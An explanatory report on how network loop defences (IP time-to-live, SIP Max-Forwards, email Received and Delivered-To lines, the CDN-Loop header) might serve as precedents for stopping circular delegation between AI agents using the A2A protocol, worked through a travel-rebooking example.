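# Hop limits and loop detection as precedents for stopping circular delegation between AI agents

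## Relays, agents and the three problems of circular delegation

A hop limit is a number that travels with a message through a network. Each machine that forwards the message lowers the number by one, and forwarding stops when it reaches zero. Loop detection is any method a machine uses to recognise a message it has already handled. Network engineers have used both for decades to stop messages from circling forever. Circular delegation is a similar but newer fault, in which one AI agent hands a task to a second, the second hands part of it to a third, and the third delegates back to the first. Companies have begun to connect their agents to other companies' agents, so a circle can run through several firms, none of which sees all of it. The network remedies depend on conditions that networks mostly meet but chains of agents may not.

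### How circles arise in a network

Most machines on the Internet aren't directly connected to each other, so their messages travel through other machines. A relay is any machine or agent that receives a request and passes all or part of it to another. Each such transfer is a hop. A relay normally chooses only the next hop. An Internet router, for instance, holds a table that lists which neighbour to send packets to for each block of addresses. It doesn't need a map of the whole Internet, which is a large part of why the Internet could grow so big.

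Circles can arise when routers act on outdated information from their neighbours. Suppose a router in Leeds sends all traffic for Hull through York, which has a direct line to Hull. The line fails. York's router has an old notice from Leeds saying that Leeds can reach Hull, so it starts sending Hull's traffic to Leeds. The Leeds router's table still lists York as the route to Hull, so every packet for Hull bounces between the two routers until they have exchanged updates.

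Email can loop in the same way even when nothing has failed. Someone going on holiday sets a work mailbox to forward everything to a private one, forgetting that the private one already forwards to work. A single incoming message starts the loop, and no update will arrive to end it.

No machine is broken or hostile in either case. An administrator who inspected only one of the two routers, or one of the two mailboxes, would find a sensible rule correctly applied, because the loop exists only in the combination. The classic remedies therefore attach information to the message, where every relay can read it. IP packets carry a time-to-live, SIP requests (which set up Internet calls) carry a Max-Forwards count, and each mail server adds a Received line to the mail it handles.

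### Agents that hand tasks to one another

*Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2026) defines an AI agent as a software application that uses a large language model to interact with people or other agents to perform tasks. Developers give the model a long prompt with instructions, background documents and descriptions of the tools it may use. At each step, the model decides whether to ask the user something, call a tool, or take an action such as booking a flight, which may need a person's confirmation.

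Developers tend to tune each agent for one kind of job, so an agent will get requests it cannot handle. Rosenberg and Jennings give the example of a bank. A customer chatting with the personal banking agent asks about loans, and the agent connects the customer to the loan agent. Another customer wants to close every account, and the banking agent gives that job to a "closure agent", which works through the steps without talking to the customer. The second arrangement is delegation in the sense used here, because the banking agent stays between the customer and the closure agent and waits for a result.

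Both of the bank's agents belong to one company, which could in principle monitor everything they do. Rosenberg and Jennings also describe delegation across companies, in which a travel agent A helps a user choose destinations and dates, then delegates the booking to an airline's agent B. They suggest that protocols between agents could become the next layer of the Internet's protocol stack, above HTTP and SIP, which sit above IP. If that is right, the lower layers' problems with loops are a natural place to look for guidance.

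The originator is the person or organisation that made the original request. The delegation chain is the sequence of agents the task has passed through since.

One example, based on the travel case, is used throughout. An airline cancels a traveller's flight. The traveller asks travel agent A to deal with it, and A asks airline agent B to rebook. The new flight costs more than the old one, so B asks refund agent C, which a separate payments company runs, to approve the difference. C finds that A sold the original ticket and sends a request to A. The traveller is the originator, and the delegation chain runs from A to B to C and back to A. Each step is reasonable, but A has now received a request that its own request caused.

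Agents choose their next hop somewhat as routers do, from a description of their neighbours. Instead of a routing table, they use agent cards, public files in which each agent lists its skills, its address and the credentials it requires. A language model reads the card and judges whether the agent suits the job. That judgement is harder to predict than a table lookup, so C might delegate to A today and to another agent tomorrow.

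### What the A2A protocol carries

Agent cards are part of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for communication between agents from different vendors. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that Google published the protocol in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, that IBM's rival protocol merged into it in August 2025, and that more than 150 organisations now support it. Version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026. The project has since moved to the Agentic AI Foundation (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). Products still target version 1.0. For example, MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* list it as the supported version for a release of 2 November 2026.

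The rules are in A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*. The agent that asks is the client and the agent that answers is the server, and an agent in the middle of a chain plays both parts in turn. The client sends a message, which holds text, files or structured data. The server either answers at once or opens a task, a unit of work that passes through states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed". Along with the content come a few labels:

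- A message identifier, which the sender of the message creates.
- A task identifier, which the receiving agent creates. A client can't choose the identifier of a new task.
- A context identifier, which groups related tasks and messages into one conversation.
- An optional list of earlier tasks to which the message refers.
- A metadata field, which can hold anything that fits the data format.

In the example, A's message to B has one message identifier, and B opens a task with an identifier that B generates. B then sends C a new message with a new identifier, and C opens a second task with its own identifier. The same happens a third time when C turns to A. The protocol does not require anyone to link the three exchanges. A shared context identifier could link them, but an agent may generate a new one when it receives a message without one, and the specification advises clients against supplying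 their own unless they know how the server will treat it. B can also start a new conversation with C, in which case the context identifier no longer links C's task to A's original message.

Version 1.0 of A2A defines no hop count, no path record (a list, carried with a request, of the relays it has passed through) and no loop check. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a field-by-field reference to the protocol's data types, lists only one whole number among the named fields of a send request, the history length, which caps how many past messages the server returns. The specification defines nine errors of its own, for problems such as an unknown task or an unsupported version, but none for a request that has returned to an agent that already handled it.

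Some parts of the protocol come close to detecting circular delegation. An agent may use message identifiers to spot duplicates, which helps when a client resends a message after a network fault. It doesn't help A detect the circle, because C's message to A is new and has its own identifier. The A2A Protocol specification also recommends rate limits on all operations and monitoring for unusual patterns such as rapid task creation. These might catch a fast circle, but probably not one in which each agent works for a few minutes, and a rate limit can't distinguish a circle from heavy legitimate traffic.

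A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends that agents pass trace identifiers along in standard web headers so that engineers can later reconstruct what happened. The vendor Aion publishes an optional extension that standardises this for A2A requests. If a trace identifier survived all three hops, A could recognise its own task. But the identifiers are meant for monitoring, and the guidance includes no instruction to refuse a request whose trace an agent has seen before. Companies that don't share a logging system would also each hold only a fragment of the trace.

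Developers could put a hop count in the metadata field using an A2A extension, which gives certain metadata a fixed meaning. But by default, an agent that doesn't support an extension should ignore it and carry on, and A2A doesn't require agents to copy metadata from the requests they receive into the requests they send. If A and C both counted hops but B did not, the count would be lost at B. An agent can declare an extension compulsory in its card and reject clients that don't support it, so a group of companies could enforce a hop count among themselves. That would be an additional agreement on top of A2A, and it wouldn't apply to agents outside the group.

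The specification explicitly allows chains of paused tasks, but it has no rule for a chain that loops back on itself. An agent that needs authorisation, say to make a payment, can pause its task and ask its client for it. If that client is also an agent in the middle of a task, it can pause too and ask its own client.

### Opaque by design

A could avoid this problem if it could look inside B and see that B was about to involve C, but A2A rules out relying on this. One of the specification's guiding principles is "opaque execution", which means that agents work together using declared capabilities and exchanged information, without sharing their plans, memory or tools. In practice, according to Ghumare, a client gets a card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through.

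There are good reasons for this. An airline won't show a travel company how it prices a rebooking, and a standard that demanded such access would have few users. Under the access rules, a server must show a caller only the tasks the caller has permission to see, and should not reveal whether a hidden task exists. So A can't ask C for a list of the tasks that B has opened there. To A, a task at B appears as "working" whether it is making progress or stuck behind a circle.

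A router is also opaque to its neighbours, which cannot read its routing table on demand. However, every IP packet carries its time-to-live through each router. Opacity does little harm when the message itself carries enough information, but A2A makes very little information mandatory in its messages.

### Three problems, which need not occur together

The most obvious problem is a chain that does not end. If A treats C's request as a new job and asks B to rebook, B will ask C again, C will ask A again, and nothing in the protocol forces them to stop. The chain can also deadlock. By default, an A2A call does not return until the task has finished or paused for input. A then waits for B, B for C, and C for A, and if A can't answer C until B replies, all three are stuck. Ghumare warns that this default surprises developers even in ordinary use, because calls on long jobs time out. In a circle,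 a timeout may be the only way out of the deadlock, and an agent that retries after a timeout will start the circle again.

A separate problem is that costs multiply. Forwarding a packet takes a router very little computation, whereas a hop between agents usually requires at least one run of a language model and often paid tool calls. In a single circle of three agents, the total grows steadily, by at least three runs per round. It grows much faster when agents send out several requests for each one they receive. If B asks three agents, and every agent that receives a request asks three more, there are nine requests at the second hop and 27 at the third. This growth doesn't require a circle, so a chain of delegation can end quickly and still be expensive.

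The last problem is that agents later in the chain may not be able to tell who originated a request. A2A requires each server to authenticate its caller, so C knows that B is asking, but it doesn't require B to tell C about A or the traveller. The sender's role on a message doesn't identify the originator either, because every message from client to server has the role "user", whether the client is a person's app or the fifth agent in a chain. Rosenberg and Jennings describe two ways A can gain access to B. The user may grant A permission to act at the airline, or A's company may have its own account there. With a company account, the credentials B receives are not specific to the traveller, so B may be unable to identify the originator after only one hop.

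Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, moved three specialist agents of their in-house assistant behind A2A. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, they report that the protocol carries neither the identity of the person asking nor enough provenance for a second person to check the answer, though they would still choose A2A again. *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* (Sarker, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, finds that A2A has no defined model of a delegation chain. Its own framework would require every receiving agent to verify that the authority presented to it derives from the person or system that first authorised the task. The document does call for hop limits, but in the part on discovery, where directories of agents exchange entries.

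Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. A hop count would stop the request from circling between A, B and C, but C still wouldn't know who the traveller is. The request could also circle indefinitely even if it carried a verified record of the traveller's identity.

### Variants of the example

Small changes to the story of A, B and C alter which remedies can work. Five of them come up again later:

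- C returns the same task. A receives "rebook this traveller's cancelled flight", which is what it asked of B in the first place, and it has learned nothing that would make it act differently.
- C returns a narrower question, such as whether the traveller has already accepted a voucher. A can look this up and reply, C can then approve the payment, and the rebooking goes through. A rule that forbade any return to A would have broken a task that was about to succeed.
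- B rewrites the request. A asked for a rebooking, and B asks C to "approve a fare difference of 140 euros". If C passes that wording to A, A may have no way to connect it with its own request.
- B asks three agents at once: C, a partner airline's agent and an agent that searches for seats. Any of the three may lead back to A, and each may ask others in turn.
- C sees only B's name. It can't tell that a traveller is behind the request, and when it picks A as the agent to consult, it has no sign that A is already in the chain.

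## Hop limits: a number that must fall

IP's time-to-live and SIP's Max-Forwards are hop limits. Engineers designed them for faults like the first variant of the travel example, in which C sends A the same task that A gave to B.

### Time-to-live: from seconds to hops

Postel (1981), in *Internet Protocol*, specified the time-to-live field (TTL) as a kind of self-destruct timer for packets. It works as follows:

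1. The sender writes a starting value into the packet's header. The field has eight bits, so the value can't exceed 255.
2. Every machine that processes the header subtracts the number of seconds it spent on the packet. It must subtract at least one, even if it took less than a second.
3. If the value reaches zero before the packet reaches its destination, the machine holding the packet destroys it.

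The TTL was measured in seconds, so its maximum value of 255 limited a packet's life to 4.25 minutes. Postel wanted undeliverable packets to disappear. Some protocols that run on top of IP also assumed that old duplicates would not arrive after a certain time, and the TTL made that assumption safe.

Routers rarely take close to a second to forward a packet, so in practice each subtracts 1 from the timer, which has become a counter. The later requirements for routers, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Time to Live (TTL)*, describe the field as "effectively a hop count limit". The matching requirements for ordinary computers, in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Time-to-Live*, list ending routing loops as one of its two functions. In IPv6, the newer version of the protocol, the field is still eight bits long but has the more accurate name Hop Limit.

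Under the rules in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Time to Live*, a router checks the TTL only when it forwards a packet, so a packet can arrive at its destination with a TTL of 1. A packet that starts with a TTL of 3 can therefore make three hops. It reaches the three machines with values of 3, 2 and 1, and the third machine can accept it but not forward it.

*TTL Jumps* (Kappes, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that the router that discards a packet should also send a Time Exceeded message to the sender. The diagnostic tool traceroute sends packets with starting hop limits of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and uses each error message to identify the router where that packet's hop limit reached zero.

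### Max-Forwards in SIP

In SIP, relays called proxies pass a request from the caller's phone to the other person's phone. *SIP* (Rosenberg, 2002) requires the phone or program that creates a request to include a hop limit, called Max-Forwards, which should be 70. Each proxy copies the request with all its headers, lowers the limit by one and sends the copy on. If a request arrives without a limit, the proxy adds a limit, which should also be 70. If the limit reaches zero before the request arrives at its destination, the sender gets error 483, "Too Many Hops".

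SIP allows one more hop than IP for the same starting value. The first proxy forwards a request with a Max-Forwards of 1 and the second rejects it, while a packet with a TTL of 1 gets no further than the first router.

SIP's error message is also less useful than IP's. In *Problems with Max-Forwards Processing (and Potential Solutions)*, the SIP engineers Lawrence, Hawrylyshen and Sparks (2005) pointed out that a Time Exceeded message includes the header of the discarded packet, so the sender can see what the packet looked like when its hop count ran out. A typical 483 response didn't identify the server that had rejected the request. In their experience, requests usually ran out of hops because of a wrong route, often one that led into a loop, and rarely because the destination was too far away. An exhausted count is therefore fairly good evidence that something is wrong, but diagnosing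 the problem takes more information than the count contains.

### Why forwarding has to end

A whole number that falls at every step must eventually reach zero or below. Suppose a request starts with the number N. Each relay lowers the number by at least 1, so after k relays it is at most N − k. After N relays it is at most zero, and no relay may forward the request again. The request has then made at most N hops, or N + 1 under SIP's way of counting, whatever path it took.

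The proof needs three premises:

- Every relay lowers the number by at least one.
- No relay raises it.
- The number stays with the request, so whatever a relay sends on carries the lowered value.

The first premise is stricter than it needs to be. One relay that lowers the number is enough to end a loop, as long as the others pass it on unchanged. If B copies the number without lowering it, for example, A and C still lower it once each per round, so a starting value of 70 lasts for 35 rounds instead of 23.

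The other two premises are stricter. If B writes 70 into every request it sends, the number never falls below 68 and the circle never ends, even if A and C decrement it correctly. The same happens if B removes the number and C, following SIP's rule for missing values, starts again at 70.

Even some routers violate the second premise. Kappes and colleagues sent test packets to machines they could monitor and looked for any that arrived with a higher TTL than they started with. They also searched archives of earlier measurements for error messages that quoted an impossibly high TTL. They found at least 47 networks, including AT&T, that appear to rewrite the TTL. Of these, 43 mostly set it to 255 and the other four set it to 64.

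Their concern was that rewriting the TTL misleads traceroute, which then misses part of the route. The effect on loops depends on where the rewriting router is. A router that resets the TTL before a packet enters a loop gives the packet up to 255 more hops, while a router inside the loop can keep the packet circulating forever.

Agents are more likely to break the third premise. In A2A, B's message to C is a new message, and nothing requires B to copy a number into it. Some SIP devices also write new requests. The IETF's *Loop Detection Mechanisms for Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Back-to-Back User Agents (B2BUAs)* treats Max-Forwards as the last defence against endless loops if those devices copy its value into the new request and lower it.

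If the premises hold, a relay can discard a looping packet without detecting the loop, and it needs no information about the route or earlier requests. It also doesn't have to rely on the sender's good intentions, because the TTL field can't hold a value above 255 and a SIP proxy can reduce an inflated Max-Forwards before forwarding a request.

However, the relays have to rely on each other to count hops. That may be harder for agents than for routers, since a company that charges for every request its agent handles has no financial reason to count carefully.

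The proof also limits only the number of hops. If A, B and C are in deadlock, no request moves and the number does not fall. Postel's original rule, which subtracted for seconds, came closer to covering slow relays, but a machine that never finishes with a request never subtracts anything. The proof does not limit the number of copies either, if relays send a request to several others at once.

### What happens without a working count

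Ethernet connects machines within a building or campus. Its messages, called frames, carry no hop limit for switches to lower. When a switch receives a broadcast frame, which is meant for every machine on the local network, it sends a copy out of every port except the one the frame arrived on.

If someone connects two switches with a second cable, each switch gets back frames it has already forwarded and forwards them again. A frame does not change from one trip to the next, so the switches cannot detect the repetition and keep forwarding it. The resulting broadcast storm can fill the network until someone removes the cable or a switch fails. To prevent storms, switches commonly run a separate protocol that finds redundant links and disables them.

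An IP network can get into a similar state if the routers in a loop don't lower the TTL. Bock, Alaraj and colleagues ran into such loops in a 2021 study of denial-of-service attacks. They report, in a passage quoted in Qrator's *Routing Loops*, that they could not stop the packets arriving at their machines. The traffic continued for about six days. They believe it ended only because the loop eventually dropped a packet, though no rule required this.

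### How common loops are

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, carried out the most recent large survey. They sent test packets to random addresses in blocks belonging to 164 large Internet providers in 73 countries and regions, then examined the error messages and the changes in the Hop Limit for signs of looping. They found 281.9 million devices at the edges of these networks and 4.5 million devices prone to loops. The share of loop-prone devices in India, China and the United States has fallen substantially since a smaller study covered those countries in 2021.

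Maynard Koch and colleagues explain a common cause of routing loops in *Scanning the IPv6 Internet Using Subnet-Router Anycast Probing* (2025). A provider assigns a customer a large block of addresses and sends all traffic for the block to the customer's router. The customer uses only part of the block, and its router has no entry for the rest, so it follows its default rule and sends packets for those addresses to the provider. The provider sends them back, and each packet bounces between the two routers until its Hop Limit runs out. As in the Leeds and York example, each rule is sensible on its own. The customer can fix this with one line of configuration that tells the router to drop packets for unused addresses.

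The same study sent test packets to more than 28 billion addresses over five scans. In one of the scans, 141 million blocks of addresses triggered a loop. Most of the routers involved accounted for a single block, but a few accounted for more than a million each. Koch's *Make This One Change to Prevent Routing Loops in Your Network* gives a later figure of 419 million, but it counts much smaller blocks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

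*A Global Measurement of Routing Loops on the Internet*, by Alaraj, Bock and colleagues, is the largest survey of loops in IPv4, the older version of the protocol. In April 2022 they sent packets with starting TTLs from 246 to 255 to all 3.7 billion routable addresses. Almost no genuine path is that long, so a Time Exceeded reply is a strong sign of a loop. They counted an address only if the same router replied at two points more than two hops apart and a second scan five days later found the loop again.

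More than 24 million addresses met this test, about 0.66 per cent of those tried. A second set of scans from another university found 23 million of the same loops. The method can't find loops whose routers never lower the TTL, because those loops produce no error message.

Most of these loops were small and local. In 57 per cent of cases the loop contained two router addresses, and in over 91 per cent all the routers belonged to one network. But some crossed several networks, and three involved six. The TTL ends a loop across six operators in the same way as a loop inside one, and the operators don't need to contact each other. This makes hop limits attractive for agents run by different companies.

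Other loops form and disappear within seconds while routers exchange updates. Hengartner, Moon and colleagues studied traffic recorded on a large provider's backbone and concluded, in *Detection and Analysis of Routing Loops in Packet Traces*, that loops occur even in "perfectly engineered networks". Better administration would therefore reduce the number of loops, but networks would still need a hop limit.

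Hop limits contain loops but don't repair them. Of the looping addresses that Alaraj and colleagues found in October 2021, 19 million were still looping, or looping again, six months later. Koch's team contacted 5,340 network operators, and by May 2025 the number of looping blocks had fallen by 7.7 million, only about 5 per cent of the total. One likely reason is that the limit works well enough that operators don't notice the fault. Similarly, a hop limit could end one circular task between agents A, B and C but leave them able to form the same circle with the next traveller's request.

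### Choosing the starting value

The starting value has to be at least the number of hops in the longest legitimate path, or relays will discard requests that would have arrived. But relays keep forwarding a looping request until the count runs out, so a higher starting value means more work for them in every loop. Rosenberg gives both reasons for SIP's starting value of 70. It was large enough that no SIP network would reject a request that wasn't looping, and small enough to limit the load on proxies when a loop did occur. He advised using lower values only with caution, in networks whose layout the sender knows. IP senders typically use fixed values such as 32, 64, 128 or 255, according to Kappes and colleagues.

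With a limit of 70, a request can go around a loop of three relays 23 times, with one hop left over, or around a loop of two 35 times. Nothing stops the request on its second visit to a relay, even though a person looking at the path would see the problem immediately.

Some SIP developers wanted a tighter limit. Lawrence and colleagues describe a test event at which every proxy in one experiment reduced any Max-Forwards value above 20 to 20. No specification had recommended that number, and they attribute the choice to "folklore". They advise against lowering the cap to defend against attacks, because requests would not reach as far and existing systems might stop working.

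*SIP Trunk*, a post on Cisco's community forum, may describe a hop limit that was too low for some routes. Calls to certain numbers failed with error 483, and the user's system was sending them with a Max-Forwards of 13. However, a loop on those routes would have produced the same error.

For packets, a generous limit usually does little harm, because even 255 pointless hops use almost no resources. The load can still add up if many packets loop. In *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies*, Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues (2008) remind developers of the "constant multiplier": even when each proxy forwards to only one other, a looping request generates as many messages as the limit allows. Hengartner and colleagues note that looping packets also delay other traffic on the same links.

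The multiplier matters more for agents because each hop is much more expensive. Suppose each hop takes one minute and costs 10 cents in model use. A normal chain of three hops then takes three minutes and costs 30 cents. A loop that runs to a limit of 70 hops takes 70 minutes and costs 7 dollars, while the traveller waits for a flight. If each agent does extensive research, a hop could cost a dollar and the loop 70 dollars.

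A delegation loop may also have side effects. Forwarding the same packet 23 times changes only the packet's header, but an airline agent that handles the same rebooking 23 times might reserve 23 seats if its developers didn't guard carefully against repeats. Those seats would stay reserved after the loop ended.

For these reasons, the limit for agents should be much lower than 70, but it's harder to choose than a limit for networks. Network engineers had some idea of how long legitimate paths could get. The length of a delegation chain depends on a language model's output at each step, and an agent that usually answers by itself may need help from two others with an unusual question. The people who set the limit may not know which companies' agents will take part.

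### The travel example with limits of 3, 5 and 70

Suppose A, B and C all follow the rules. A sets a hop limit in its first request to B. Each agent lowers the limit before delegating further, counting as IP does, so an agent that receives a request with a limit of 1 may answer it but may not pass it on. Answers return along the chain without lowering the limit.

In the first of four cases, C returns the original task to A, and each agent keeps delegating for as long as it can. In the second, C asks A whether the traveller has accepted a voucher, and A looks this up in its own records, so the chain ends after three hops.

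The third case is the same, except that another company keeps the voucher records, so A has to ask that company's agent, D. This case takes four hops. In the fourth case, D finds that a partner issued the voucher and asks the partner's agent, E, which has to check with a shop's agent, F. This case takes six hops.

| Starting value | C returns the same task | A answers C itself | A asks D | D asks E, which asks F |
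|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stops at A after 3 hops | Succeeds | Fails at A | Fails at A |
| 5 | Stops at C after 5 hops | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails at E |
| 70 | Stops at B after 70 hops | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A limit of 3 stops the loop after one round, which costs 30 cents at the illustrative price. It also allows the useful question in the second case, because A can answer without delegating. But it blocks the third case one hop before the answer, so the traveller pays for three hops of work by A, B and C and gets no flight.

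With a limit of 5, that case succeeds, but the loop runs for most of a second round, which costs another 20 cents. This limit still blocks the fourth case, in which no agent has made a mistake. With a limit of 70, all the legitimate chains succeed, but the loop makes 23 full rounds and costs 7 dollars.

If chains like the fourth are rare, 5 looks like a reasonable choice here, and 10 would allow some margin while capping the cost at 1 dollar. Someone would have to measure real delegation chains to know whether that margin is enough. No starting value can both stop the loop at A and let A ask D, because A receives the same number in both cases. To tell them apart, A would need to know whether the request had already been to B.

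## Path records: a list of where a request has been

A path record could help A with this choice. Suppose A's request to B carried a list of the relays it had passed through, and B and C each added their names. When C asks A, the list is A, B, C. A can see that B has already had the request and D hasn't, so it can ask D about the voucher without asking B again. Email has carried path records for decades, though many mail servers only count the entries.

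### Received lines

When a mail server accepts a message, it adds a line at the top giving the sending machine, the receiving machine and the time. One example in the IETF's *SMTP* (2025), a revision of the email standard, begins "Received: from bar.com by foo.com". The next server puts its line above that one. Relays may not alter the existing headers of a well-formed message, so the lines form a history with the latest server first.

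Section 6.3 of the published standard, RFC 5321 (Klensin's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, 2008), advises servers that detect loops by counting Received lines to reject a message only when it has a large number of them, normally at least 100. The IETF's revision keeps this figure and describes counting as "effective, although rarely optimal". Servers may use another method, but they must be able to detect and stop trivial loops.

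The revision does not seem to have replaced the 2008 text yet. In a draft approval notice for the revision, *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, the IETF asks the editor to group it with two companion documents. One of these, Klensin and Murchison's *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (2026), was still waiting for author input on 4 November 2026.

Common mail servers have much lower limits than 100. Sendmail's default is 25, according to O'Reilly's *Sendmail, 3rd Edition*, which recommends 50 or more. Exim's was 30 in 2020, when *Default received_headers_max should be increased dramatically* (Jackson, 2020) asked its developers to raise it to 100. Postfix's is 50. qmail allows 100, but according to Bernstein, its author, it also counts another kind of line.

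Jackson had received a report that a server with a limit of 25 Received lines had blocked a genuine message. A message Jackson sent to a work mailing list had 17. Many of these lines come from machines within one organisation. Each pass through Microsoft's Exchange software adds three, spam filters usually add at least one, and tasks that once shared a machine now often run on separate ones. A company moving from its own Exchange servers to Microsoft's online service may add seven lines by itself.

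Pennock (2020), an Exim developer, replied that in his experience only loops had ever reached 30, but that 100 was reasonable. *Suspected mail loop - Not* (2023), a thread on the Exim users' list, concerns a legitimate message from IBM that had passed through 29 servers. Later in the thread, a user whose server still had a limit of 30 decided to raise it to 50.

### A hop limit set by the receiver

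A line count is a hop limit that counts up from zero, and each server compares it with its own threshold. If a server accepts up to T lines and a message arrives with L, then T − L corresponds to the remaining time-to-live. The proof that forwarding must end also applies, provided that every relay adds at least one line and no relay removes any.

The main difference is that each receiver sets its own limit, so a sender can't grant a message more hops. A message gets through only if it stays within every limit on its path. Dukhovni (2020) pointed out in reply to Jackson that if Exim allowed 100 lines, its users' mail would still bounce from any Postfix server further along that allowed 50. Dukhovni suggested that Exim adopt 50 instead.

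This arrangement is useful when different companies run the agents. The payments company behind agent C could refuse any request that had passed through five agents, without relying on A to choose a sensible starting value. But A couldn't know in advance how long a chain the other companies would accept. The traveller also couldn't authorise a longer chain for an unusually complicated rebooking, because the strictest company on the path would still refuse it.

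Strict thresholds also give other relays a reason to delete the record. A mailing list often forwards a message to its subscribers with the Received lines it arrived with. *Limiting Received headers in outgoing messages*, from the manual for the mailing-list program ezmlm-idx, warns that these inherited lines can push messages over the limit at badly configured servers, and offers a way to reduce their number. In *Maximum hop count exceeded*, Turnbull (2010) thought it sensible for users of another list program, Mailman, to remove all but one of the lines added by the list's own machine, since its logs would hold the same information.

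Deleting Received lines helps a legitimate message arrive, but it also gives a looping message more hops. Cisco's mail gateway stops messages at 100 Received lines, and Cisco lists the removal of those lines as a common cause of runaway mail loops.

### Looking for one's own name

Counting the entries in the list without comparing their names cannot distinguish a long legitimate path from a loop. Axway's *KB Article #102272* explains that any 100 Received lines will stop a message at the company's gateway, even if no server appears twice.

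*More intelligent mail loop detection* (Youngman, 2007) describes a different kind of mistake, in which Youngman's server bounced messages that had already escaped from a loop. Another organisation's server had repeatedly passed the messages to itself, adding a line to their path records each time, so they arrived with too many lines. Youngman asked for a check on whether the receiving server had received a message before.

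A server can do this by searching the Received lines for its own name. In *Loop control* (2001), a thread on a mailing list about the email format, Dave Crocker suggested counting only the lines that name the server's own domain and bouncing messages with more than three or four. He didn't want to bounce a message on its first return, because messages can legitimately pass through the same site more than once. Another participant agreed that three or four would suit some systems but needed 12, because each step inside their own system added a line.

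The Delivered-To line allows a more precise check, because it records an address instead of a machine. A server that delivers a message to a mailbox adds a line with the mailbox's address. If the message comes back for the same address, the server finds the line and refuses the message. An IETF draft that defines the field lists loop detection and tracing a message's path among its uses.

The Delivered-To check works well on the holiday loop, in which a work mailbox and a private mailbox forward to each other. The work server records the work address on the message and forwards it to the private mailbox. When the message returns, the work server finds that address and stops the loop after one round. Counting alone would allow about 25 rounds if each server added one Received line per visit and both allowed 50 lines. The Delivered-To check also lets one server handle the same message twice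 for two different people, which a search for the server's name might prevent.

Some software that reads these lines still only counts them. The *loop* plugin for qpsmtpd, another mail server, counts Received and Delivered-To lines as qmail does. Its documentation calls this a "kluge" that at least prevents endless loops. Bernstein regards hop counting as a last resort, and another page on Bernstein's site warns that "even a finite loop can do practically infinite damage".

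A server can sensibly use both methods, because the search for a name catches an ordinary loop early and the count catches a loop that the search misses.

### Loops between content delivery networks

Mail servers share a standard format for their path records. Content delivery networks (CDNs) had no shared format for detecting loops until 2019, and an attacker could exploit the differences between the networks.

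A CDN keeps copies of websites on servers near their visitors. If a server doesn't have a copy of the page a visitor wants, it forwards the request to a destination the website's owner has chosen. This is normally the owner's server, but it can be another CDN. A malicious owner could therefore tell one CDN to forward requests to a second, the second to a third, and the third back to the first.

In *Forwarding-Loop Attacks in Content Delivery Networks* (2016), Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested 16 commercial CDNs. They connected each CDN in a loop with a server of their own, then removed or changed headers to see which ones the CDN relied on to stop the loop. Nine of the 16 used headers to stop loops. Two of these, Akamai and Tencent, counted hops and appeared to stop at 12 and 6 respectively. The other seven looked for a sign that the request had already visited their servers, such as a hostname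 or an IP address.

These checks worked against loops inside one CDN but failed in loops between CDNs, because one company's servers could remove or overwrite the headers another company used to detect them. MaxCDN let its customers remove any header from a request. Four other CDNs overwrote Via, a standard header that Alibaba, CloudFront and Level3 relied on. An attacker needed only one suitable CDN in the loop to disable the others' checks, and the study concluded that all 16 CDNs were vulnerable.

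To demonstrate the attack, Chen and colleagues built a loop through Cloudflare, CDN77, MaxCDN and a server of their own. They set MaxCDN to delete every header that could reveal the loop or make the request grow, and added a 0.6-second delay at their own server to limit the load. They sent one request, which circulated for more than five hours and passed through their server 17,266 times. A connection failure apparently ended the loop.

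This loop crossed only three companies' networks. For most of the others, the conclusion rests on separate tests of how their servers handled headers. Akamai disputed the danger to its own service, saying in a statement reproduced in CERT/CC's *Akamai Technologies, Inc. Affected* (2016) that it was confident its existing counter-measures were adequate. Baidu told the researchers that it had seen a few real attacks of this kind. It had added its own header in response, but hadn't foreseen that other CDNs could undo the protection.

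Chen and colleagues also found that loops sometimes end for reasons unrelated to loop detection. Most CDNs add something to a request's headers at each hop, and every CDN refuses requests whose headers are too large. In a local test, the web server Nginx forwarded a request to itself 511 times in about a tenth of a second before the header became too big. When the researchers removed the size limit, the request made 28,231 rounds in five seconds and stopped only because the machine ran out of ports for new connections. A path record that grows at each hop can therefore act as a rough hop limit even if no relay reads it.

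Timeouts can also end a loop. When a relay gives up waiting for an answer, it closes its connection to the next relay. If each relay then cancels its own onward request, the cancellations travel around the loop faster than the request and eventually catch it. But one relay that doesn't cancel is enough to keep the loop going, as CDN77 did in the five-hour test. CDN77 and Fastly defended this behaviour as good for performance. An agent that keeps working on a task after its client has given up would similarly keep a loop going.

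Retries made some loops worse. CloudFront retried an unanswered request after 30 and 60 seconds, and each retry started another loop. One request from the researchers became 3,096 in 156 seconds.

### The CDN-Loop header

Fastly, CDN77 and Verizon told the researchers that they favoured a shared header for detecting loops. Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan (2019), who worked for Akamai, Fastly and Cloudflare, defined one called CDN-Loop in RFC 8586, *Loop Detection in Content Delivery Networks (CDNs)*. Each CDN should add its identifier to the header of every request it forwards or generates. If a request arrives with the CDN's own identifier already in the header, the request has already passed through that CDN.

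The identifier stands for a whole CDN, so any of its servers can recognise it. It should preferably be a hostname the CDN's operator controls. The standard also allows a pseudonym, but two CDNs might accidentally choose the same one unless they take precautions, such as using a long random value.

CDN-Loop works only if every relay preserves it, so CDNs must not let their customers change or remove it. HTTP already had the Via header, designed partly to detect loops. However, some web servers switch off certain features when a request contains Via, which makes it a poor choice for a header that must always be present. Ludin and colleagues wanted relays to use CDN-Loop only for detecting loops.

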